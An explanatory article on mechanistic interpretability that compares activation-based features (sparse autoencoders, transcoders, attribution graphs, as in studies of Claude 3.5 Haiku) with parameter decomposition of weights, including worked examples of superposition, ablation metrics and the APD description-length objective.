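# Parameter decomposition and activation features as rival accounts of a neural network's basic units

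## Weights, activations and the search for a network's parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Researchers usually try to split a network into parts, find out what each part does, and explain the whole by how the parts act together, but they disagree about what the parts are. The most popular approach is to look for them in the network's activations, the numbers it computes at its hidden layers for a particular input. Since January 2025, a smaller number of researchers have looked for them in the weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training fixes and that determine the network's activations for any input.

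### What a layer and a transformer compute

A network passes a list of numbers, called a vector, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, usually adds constants called biases, and applies a nonlinearity, a simple function that acts on each number separately. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if the weight matrix has rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1), there are no biases, and the input is (3, 1), the multiplication gives 1×3 + 2×1 = 5 and −1×3 + 1×1 = −2, and ReLU turns (5, −2) into (5, 0). Each of the two output positions is a neuron. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of such layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

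Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token's position. Each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions. An MLP layer works on each position separately. One matrix maps the vector to a larger set of neurons, the nonlinearity acts on them, and a second matrix maps the result back. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

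An attention layer consists of several attention heads, each with four matrices. From the vector x_i at position i, a head computes a query W_Q x_i, a key W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. It takes the dot product of position i's query with the key of every position j up to i, and softmax turns these products into shares A_ij that sum to one. The head sums the values, weighted by these shares, to get r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and adds W_O r_i to the residual stream. The query and key matrices therefore determine which positions the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies and in what form. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are summed.

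Elhage and colleagues point out that, because of this additive design, no axis of the residual stream is special. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to treat a single coordinate of the stream as one of the network's parts. There is some reason to treat an MLP neuron as one, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and a rotation there would change the result. Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have already added to the stream.

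### Ablation and two measures of damage

To find out whether a part matters, researchers ablate it, which means removing it wholly or partly, and run the network again to see how the output changes. Removal can mean setting an activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the average in its main tests and warns that zeros can push a network outside its normal range. A partial ablation multiplies the part by a number between 0 and 1.

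Two quantities, cross-entropy loss and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measure the damage. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the tokens of a real text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. KL divergence compares the intact network's predictions p with the altered network's predictions q by summing p log(p/q) over all possible next tokens. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the intact network gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.1, and the altered network gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. An alteration that happened to improve the predictions would lower the cross-entropy but still produce a positive KL divergence, so KL divergence is the better test of whether the altered network behaves like the original.

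### Why neurons, heads and layers make poor parts

The obvious candidates for a network's basic units are the pieces its architecture already supplies, such as neurons. Some neurons do stand for one property of the input. Image classifiers, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves and to little else. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with a single clear meaning seem rare in large language models. Knowing that a polysemantic neuron was active on a sentence gives us little information about how the network handled it.

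Conversely, one role may need several neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, uses together on many prompts. One group, of six neurons in six different layers, raises the probability of words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing those six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Zeroing all but ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers gave a median of only 0.053. The ten were the original six and four neurons of a kind that ranks among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

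No single neuron in the group is responsible for "an". With the other neurons in those layers already gone, deleting any one of the six left the mean divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, while deleting all six raised it to 4.56. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. Such redundancy can make ablation misleading, because someone who removed the six one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. But in another group, which copies words from earlier in the prompt, deleting a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

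Attention heads and layers are no better as basic units. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that even the simple behaviour of attending to the previous token was spread over several heads of a small language model. A whole layer is far too coarse a unit, since each MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons and contributes to many behaviours. A single behaviour can also span layers, as the "an" rule does by using six of them.

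Some researchers think that the field gave up on neurons too early. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs. About 200 MLP neurons were nearly enough, roughly the same number of units as they needed with learned activation features. Earlier comparisons had counted the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, where no axis is special. Counting neurons just after the nonlinearity instead made the sets about a hundred times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap. This is good evidence that a few neurons can carry one behaviour, but those neurons may also do other things, and four sets of templated sentences about verb agreement are a narrow test. In a broader search, Shilov and colleagues found a small group of neurons that accounted for at least one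 layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, against 3% for a random baseline. They caution that their method may have missed groups on the other prompts. The true share could therefore be higher, but neurons have not so far provided a complete set of parts.

### Superposition

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it is usually taken to correspond to a direction in activation space. A layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron.

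*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses colour to show how two dimensions can represent three features. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly round a circle. When only green is present, the activation vector is (−0.5, 0.87). Its dot products with the three directions are −0.5 for red, 1 for green and −0.5 for blue. ReLU clips the negative values to zero, so a later layer recovers green exactly. When red and green appear together, their vectors add to (0.5, 0.87), and red and green each come out at 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, the sum is (0, 0), the same as when there is no colour. The scheme works as long as the colours seldom occur together.

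Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead a network to this arrangement. They trained small ReLU networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network stored each of the two most important ones in its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Storing features in directions that are not quite at right angles causes interference, the small false signals that each feature adds to the readings of the others. These were toy networks with made-up inputs, and the researchers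 said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones.

### Rank-one matrices

For weights, the usual equivalent of a single direction is a rank-one matrix, which is the outer product of two vectors, u and v. The entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of v. With u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 3), the matrix has rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). Multiplying the matrix by an input x gives u multiplied by the dot product of v and x. For x = (1, 1), the dot product is 4 and the output is (8, 4). For x = (3, −1), the dot product is 0, and so is the output. Researchers call v the read vector because only the part of the input along v affects the output, and they call u the write vector because the output always lies along u.

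Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in many ways. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves every input unchanged, is the sum of one piece that reads and writes (1, 0) and one that reads and writes (0, 1). It is also the sum of a piece that reads and writes (1, 1) and a piece that reads and writes (1, −1), each multiplied by a half. A third sum uses three pieces, each of which reads and writes one of the colour directions above and is multiplied by two-thirds. Bushnaq and colleagues allow a matrix more pieces than it has rows or columns so that the pieces can match features in superposition. Since all these sums give the same matrix and the same outputs, choosing between them requires a criterion beyond the weights themselves, and much of the disagreement about weight-based methods is over what that criterion should be.

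### The question of basic units

Here, a basic unit is the kind of part someone uses to explain a network. An ontology is the wider list of the kinds of thing the explanation assumes the network contains, such as features and the connections between them. The field's vocabulary is not settled. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts four uses of the word "feature" alone (single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit) and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

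Accuracy alone cannot settle which parts to use. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long and full of parts with no single role. A good set of parts has to make the explanation shorter or clearer without making it false. It is also unclear whether a large network has one best set. Even Bushnaq and colleagues, who hope to find a network's true mechanisms, concede in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy examples.

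Suppose that a language model has learned that the sky is blue. Someone who starts from activations looks for directions that represent the sky and the colour blue, and then asks how activity along one leads to activity along the other. Braun and colleagues, who use this example, look for the stored fact itself, as a single vector in the space of all the network's weights. The vector might be spread over many neurons and several layers, and deleting it would do no harm on inputs unrelated to the sky. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account of the 2026 work from the company where its lead researchers are based, makes a similar case for weights, arguing that activations are the inputs and outputs of computations and that a catalogue of them leaves the computations unexplained.

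Parameter decomposition and the study of activation features overlap. A rank-one piece of a weight matrix consists of two directions in activation space, one on the input side and one on the output side. Weights matter only through their effect on the activations that actually occur, so a piece whose input direction is orthogonal to all the activations it receives does nothing.

### A short chronology

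The activation-based approach took its present form with *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 4, 2023), which extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. It used dictionary learning with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few learned directions at a time. Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input in a similar way, followed in 2024.

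Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025 and tested it on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Each of its parts took up as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced those parts with rank-one pieces and checked them with random partial ablations, again on toy networks. The adversarial version, which searches for the ablations that do the most harm, was applied to a small but real language model with four layers and 67 million weights, in a paper dated April 2026 that Goodfire published on May 5. Braun, Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey worked on all three methods, so much of the weight-based approach comes from one small group.

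In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, who are outside that group, published *Weights Read and Write Features*. Their decomposition method learns activation features and weight pieces together and ties each piece to a feature that it reads or writes. They applied it to models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion weights, though their main comparison with the adversarial method covers one weight matrix in each of three models.

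## The case for activation features as the basic units

Chris Olah and the interpretability team at Anthropic have done the most to develop the view that a network's basic units are features of its activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that features make up a model's computation as cells make up living things, and that these features interact in circuits. They add in a footnote that the comparison is loose, because a cell is well defined and their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

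### Features as sparse directions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues separate two claims. The first, decomposability, is that one can describe a network's activations in terms of features whose meanings do not depend on each other's values. Without decomposability, one would have to think about the whole network at once. The second, linearity, is that each feature corresponds to a direction, and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, as in the colour example. Only the step from feature strengths to activations has to be linear, so a feature may still be a very complicated function of the input.

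Some of the evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. Elhage and colleagues also argue that the architecture makes linear features likely. A neuron takes the dot product of its input and its weights, so it responds more strongly the better the two match. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step if its weights point in the feature's direction. Features represented nonlinearly would take extra layers to decode.

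Such codes are possible. Elhage and colleagues give a formula, t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z, that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.5, it gives t = 0.35, whose first digit stores x roughly and whose remaining digits store y. They doubt that networks often do this, because a network would have to unpack the numbers before using them in most computations, and because training would have trouble learning the formula's sharp jumps. They present this as an intuition about what training favours.

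The other part of the view is that features are sparse, meaning that few are present on any one input. A language model can recognise many moderately famous people, probably more than it has neurons, but a typical sentence mentions only one or two. Sparsity keeps interference low. It also makes it possible in principle to recover superposed features, since mathematicians have shown that one can often reconstruct a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if most entries in the long list are zero. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger, sparser network in which each feature has its own neuron. On this view, the aim of interpretability is to recover the larger network.

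Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their toy models, so they can say that sparse structure in superposition is the "ground truth" there and not just a convenient interpretation. For a language model, nobody has a list of the true features.

### Three definitions of a feature

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and objected to each. One definition, that a feature is any function of the input, is too broad. It would count "cat" and "car" as features, but also "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures of features. It also leaves out that the same features seem to form repeatedly in different models.

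Another definition was that a feature is a property that humans can understand. This leaves out features that nobody understands yet. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described, and it would be strange not to call that structure a feature.

Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they turn up in vision models above a certain size. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular. They also noted in a footnote that any particular feature should get its own neuron at some network size, provided that features differ in importance, but that even an enormous network may keep a large share of its features in superposition. The definition is therefore little help with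 features that researchers have only hypothesised or seen in superposition, which is the much more common case. Elhage and colleagues kept it as a working definition and warned against committing to any definition too early.

Later work has mostly relied on a practical substitute. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses "feature" for the units of a trained dictionary, which other researchers call latents. Calling them latents leaves open whether each one corresponds to something the network represents. That is reasonable, since a larger dictionary can split one broad latent into several narrower ones.

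### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary for the activations at one place in a network. Each latent i has a read direction e_i, a bias b_i and a write direction d_i. Given an activation vector x, the standard form computes

a_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = Σ_i a_i d_i + d_0

Here a_i is the activation of latent i, d_0 is a constant vector, and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x. There are usually many more latents than x has dimensions. Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimise the average, over many activation vectors, of

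L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i a_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on each active latent, proportional to its activation a_i times the length ‖d_i‖ of its write direction. Without the length, training could lower the penalty by shrinking a_i and stretching d_i to compensate. The coefficient λ scales the penalty. With λ = 0.1, a latent with a write direction of length 1 and an activation of 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. A higher λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

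A sparse autoencoder finds directions in the activations but does not show how the network computed them. A transcoder goes some way towards this by predicting the output of an MLP layer from its input. If x is the vector that enters the layer and y the vector that leaves it, the transcoder computes a_i from x as before, adds up the write directions to get a prediction ŷ, and minimises

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ_i a_i ‖d_i‖

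A transcoder differs from an autoencoder only in its training target, but this change lets its latents stand in for an MLP layer's neurons. Tracing how one autoencoder latent affects another across an MLP layer requires going through thousands of polysemantic neurons. When a transcoder replaces the layer, researchers can trace the effect from latent to latent.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

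A transcoder for a single layer has a drawback that *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) explains clearly. A feature that appears in one layer often goes on influencing later ones, and separate transcoders tend to rediscover it in each layer as if it were new. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting a latent read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the activations at layer ℓ are

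a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

and the prediction for that layer's MLP output is

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

The rows of W_enc^ℓ are the read directions at layer ℓ, and the columns of W_dec^{k→ℓ} are the directions that latents from layer k write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU passes a number on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero. The training objective is

L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

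The first term adds up the squared errors over all layers. In the second, ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the combined length of latent i's decoder vectors. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and the constant c controls how quickly it does so. Each strongly active latent therefore adds about λ to the loss, which makes the penalty roughly proportional to the number of active latents.

Ameisen and colleagues then replace all of a model's MLP layers with the transcoder's predictions and keep the attention layers unchanged. They trained transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small model with 18 layers. With ten million latents, the small model's replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because it left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, but a replacement that disagrees this often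 still cannot simply be used in place of the original network.

For this reason, they build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention shares and the divisors that the model uses to rescale its activations at their values from the original run. At every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. These steps guarantee that the local replacement gives exactly the original output, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute it in the same way.

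An attribution graph maps this local model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the error terms and the possible next tokens. An edge from latent s to latent t has the value a_s × w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the summed weight of all the linear paths from the output of s to the input of t, including those through the frozen attention heads. If a_s is 2 and w is 0.6, the edge has the value 1.2. The input to a latent, before JumpReLU, is the sum of its incoming edges.

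Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. They then group similar latents by hand. On a prompt that mentions "Digital", for example, they treat three latents for different uses of that word as one node.

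Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next, and the cross-layer graph merged them into latents in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read. However, the Copenhagen latents in the per-layer graph also activated Denmark latents, and the two groups then reinforced each other. If the original network does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

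### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with several paths running in parallel. On one path, latents for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a latent for that pair of final digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Other paths carry less exact information about size. For example, latents for "about 30" and "about 59" lead to one for sums near 92. The paths meet in a latent for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95.

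The calculation needs an intermediate step, such as the latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", because no latent can detect a sum such as 5 directly from the two numbers. A latent's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so its inputs on 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its inputs on 1+3 and 2+4. If the latent is active on both of the first two, it must also be active on at least one of the other two, whose sums are 4 and 6.

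To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of latents in the original model to the negative of their normal values. Negating a final-digit latent suppressed the rest of the final-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing "ends in 6" made the model output 98 with high confidence, which has the right tens digit and the final digit of 9+9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model output 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the exact numbers. The experiment is good evidence that the two paths are separate, but weaker evidence for the details of the arithmetic.

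A graph like this is incomplete. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%. The graph represents the missing part as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path cannot be traced back past them. In one representative graph for the small model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens and the rest to error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, 37% traced back to the tokens. In one case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

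Freezing attention leaves another gap. After a text that mentions "Aunt Sally", a model that reads "Aunt" again will predict "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raised the score of the later one, but it leaves out the interesting part, which is that an attention head picked out the earlier "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt". Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presented a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and to add those interactions to the graphs.

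Another question is whether a transcoder is mechanistically faithful, meaning that its parts reflect how the network computes its output. Ameisen and colleagues compared the strength of one latent's influence on another in their graphs with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. The rank correlation was a respectable 0.72. When they perturbed the local replacement and the original model in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. Transcoders can also be brittle when test conditions change.

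### Evidence from a production model

The strongest practical argument for activation features is that researchers have already used them to learn about a large commercial model. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, when it was Anthropic's lightweight production model. Researchers have applied adversarial parameter decomposition only to a small four-layer model.

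Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin or worked out the state first, and their attribution graph showed some of both. One path ran from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin, while another went more directly from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain unless the model was using a representation of the state.

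Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of planning. When the model was given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing these latents and activating one for "green" changed the probabilities for the second line's last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

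The researchers acknowledge that they selected these successes. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A quarter is a low rate for a method meant to identify a network's basic units, but it is much more than anyone has achieved with weight components on a commercial language model.

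Other researchers can now use the same approach, because in May 2025 Anthropic released a library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weights models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Some more recent evidence also suggests that different models share representations, as Elhage and colleagues expected of features. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports a circuit that one language model uses to write sentences of a given length and reuses in many other tasks. The circuit represents length and position with the same geometry that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses. This supports the idea of common representations more than it supports any particular dictionary of latents.

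### Weights as connections between features

Researchers who start from features do not ignore weights. They treat them as the connections between features, much as one might study the weights between neurons. Two latents in different layers have no weight of their own in the original network, so researchers calculate a virtual weight, the dot product of what the earlier latent writes and what the later one reads. For a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues first add up everything the earlier latent writes to the layers in between:

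V_st = (Σ_ℓ d_s^ℓ) · e_t

Here d_s^ℓ is what latent s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the read direction of latent t. Unlike an edge in an attribution graph, a virtual weight is the same for every prompt. In principle, a complete set of virtual weights would describe the whole replacement model, apart from connections through attention.

Superposition produces virtual weights between unrelated features. In the colour example, green gave a reading of −0.5 for red. If one latent writes green and a later latent reads red, the virtual weight between them is −0.5, even if the network has learned no relation between the two colours. The weight exists only because three features share two dimensions. With millions of latents in one residual stream, almost every pair has some virtual weight of this kind. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a latent for naming games, many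 of them led to latents with no obvious relation to games.

To fix this, they multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two latents are active together, E[a_t a_s] / E[a_t], where E is the average over a large body of text. More of the game latent's top connections then made sense. But the adjustment can make a tiny weight look important, and it handles inhibition badly. If one latent always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the measure is zero and the connection looks irrelevant.

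Restricting the domain to addition worked better. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the latents active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these latents were interpretable. For instance, latents for answers ending in 5 received input from latents for 6+9 and 7+8. This is roughly the goal of the larger programme, but addition is an unusually tidy subject.

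### Interference weights in a tiny language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried to measure how serious the problem is. They define interference weights as linear interactions between interpretable parts, through the residual stream, that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million weights and replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 latents. They then computed all of the virtual weights between the model's tokens, positions, latents and outputs, which numbered about 331 million, over a hundred times the number of weights in the original model.

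In one of their examples, the model has to finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE with "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect the weight has makes the prediction worse. The model gets the word right because other contributions outweigh this weight's effect.

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities in either direction:

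½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and Var_p is the variance under the model's own probabilities p. Suppose a weight adds 0.2 to the score of one token and nothing to the rest. The result is 0.005 if that token has a probability of 0.5, but about 0.00002 if it has a probability of 0.001. A large weight to a very unlikely token therefore scores close to zero. The "utions" weight scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN", and ranking by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place.

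Across the whole model, a weight's size was a poor guide to whether it was helpful, because helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The largest weights were the useful ones for a latent that responds to Chinese text, and they favoured pieces of Chinese characters. But the largest weights for a latent that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages pointed to Arabic script and were useless or harmful. Effectiveness was a better guide, because the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but it did not separate helpful weights from harmful ones in the middle of the range.

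Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing the interference would leave a sparse model that could be read like a program. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But performance fell badly when they kept only 1%, which is about as many weights as the original model had. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. They estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require 2.43% of the weights, or about eight million, and keeping 99% would require 13.6%. Those estimates ignore the combined effect of removing many weights at once.

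A large weight between two features is not evidence that the model uses the connection. Even without its interference, this very small model had tens of millions of helpful connections between its tokens, latents and outputs, far too many to understand. Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem is their choice of basis, meaning the set of parts between which they measured weights, and that a better way of scoring weights would not help much. Their transcoder was imperfect, with several polysemantic latents, and they left the attention heads whole. A better dictionary might therefore help, but so might parts of another kind. They point out that parameter decomposition would also have interference, because a component that writes to the residual stream and a later one that reads from it have a virtual weight between them.

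## The case for weight components and the first method

The 331 million virtual weights that Turner and colleagues counted in a one-layer model illustrate a problem Braun and colleagues had described in January 2025. Training a dictionary makes its latents sparse, but it doesn't make the connections between them sparse. A larger dictionary has more connections, even if the layer it describes does something very simple, so a description that starts from activations can be longer than the network itself. Dictionary methods also need a new design for each part of an architecture, such as groups of attention heads, whereas every network has weights. Braun and colleagues therefore proposed splitting the weights themselves.

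### Mechanisms as vectors in weight space

Lining up all of a network's weights in a fixed order gives one long vector, θ*. Training starts from a random vector and changes it step by step, so the final vector holds whatever the network has learned. Braun and colleagues argue that this makes weight space the natural place to look for mechanisms. They propose that a mechanism is a vector with as many entries as θ*, and that its non-zero entries show which weights it uses.

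This argument is weak by itself, because a vector that holds everything a network has learned may not split neatly into separate skills. Braun and colleagues support it by listing the requirements for a space of mechanisms. Each mechanism does part of what the network does, so the space must range from the whole network to nothing. Weight space does, because it contains both θ* and the zero vector. The space must also allow for mechanisms that span neurons, heads and layers, and for superposition, in which a network computes more functions than it has neurons. Finally, it must allow for mechanisms that work on several dimensions at once, because some of what networks represent does not seem to fit along a single direction.

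Weight space meets all of these requirements, but it also contains infinitely many vectors unrelated to how the network works. Braun and colleagues therefore add three conditions. The components should be faithful, meaning that they add up to θ*; minimal, meaning that any one input needs as few of them as possible; and simple, meaning that each involves as little of the network's machinery as possible. Faithfulness is stricter than matching behaviour. Components that add up to the original weights will behave like the original network when all are present, but a different set of weights could behave the same way. For example, a transcoder could predict an MLP layer's output perfectly without being faithful to its weights.

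All this depends on an assumption that Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity: a network's mechanisms add up to its weights, at least approximately, and one can remove the mechanisms an input does not need without changing the output. Theoretical schemes for packing many small circuits into one network satisfy this assumption, but they say it is an empirical question whether large trained networks do. They also expect a network to have no more mechanisms than weights, which would limit the number of components, whereas dictionaries of latents have no such limit.

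### Features defined by mechanisms

Braun and colleagues also suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. They argue that this avoids the problems with the definitions that Elhage and colleagues considered. A network with separate mechanisms for cats and cars has a feature for each, but it has no "cat or car" feature unless it also has a mechanism for that combination. The definition doesn't require that humans understand the property, and it doesn't depend on what a larger network would do. It also allows features with several dimensions. Because the components must add up to the original weights, adding more of them cannot keep splitting a feature. Braun and colleagues expect that a transcoder would keep splitting features, even for a layer that only applies a linear map.

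The definition changes what counts as a feature. Braun and colleagues think of components as steps in the network's algorithm rather than representations of properties of the input. If a network represents a property that none of its mechanisms responds to, that property is not a feature in their sense, though a sparse autoencoder might well find it. The definition is also only as precise as the list of mechanisms, and how finely their method divides a network depends on a number the researcher chooses.

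Braun and colleagues hope that mechanisms will also explain why latents for related things point in similar directions. For example, a latent for Einstein lies close to latents for famous people, physics and Germany. They conjecture that the Einstein latent points partly in the physics direction because the network applies its physics mechanisms to activations along that direction.

### Counting the bits

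Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) derives from the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of some data is the shortest one. Here the data are the components that a network uses on each input and how strongly it uses them. Suppose there are C components and stating the strength of one takes α bits, so stating all the strengths takes Cα bits. If the network uses only a few components, listing just those takes fewer bits, at α + log₂C each, where the log₂C bits identify the component. With 1,024 components, 8 bits of precision and five components in use, the full list takes 8,192 bits and the short one takes 90.

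This assumes that every component is a rank-one matrix in one layer. A component made of several rank-one pieces needs α bits for each piece but only one label, so the total for an input x is

L_MDL(x) = Σ_c ‖A_c(x)‖₀ · (α Σ_l rank(P_c,l) + log₂C)

Here P_c,l is the part of component c in weight matrix l. The component's attribution, A_c(x), measures its influence on the output, and ‖A_c(x)‖₀ is 0 if the attribution is zero and 1 otherwise. The log₂C term favours using few components, and the rank term favours simple ones.

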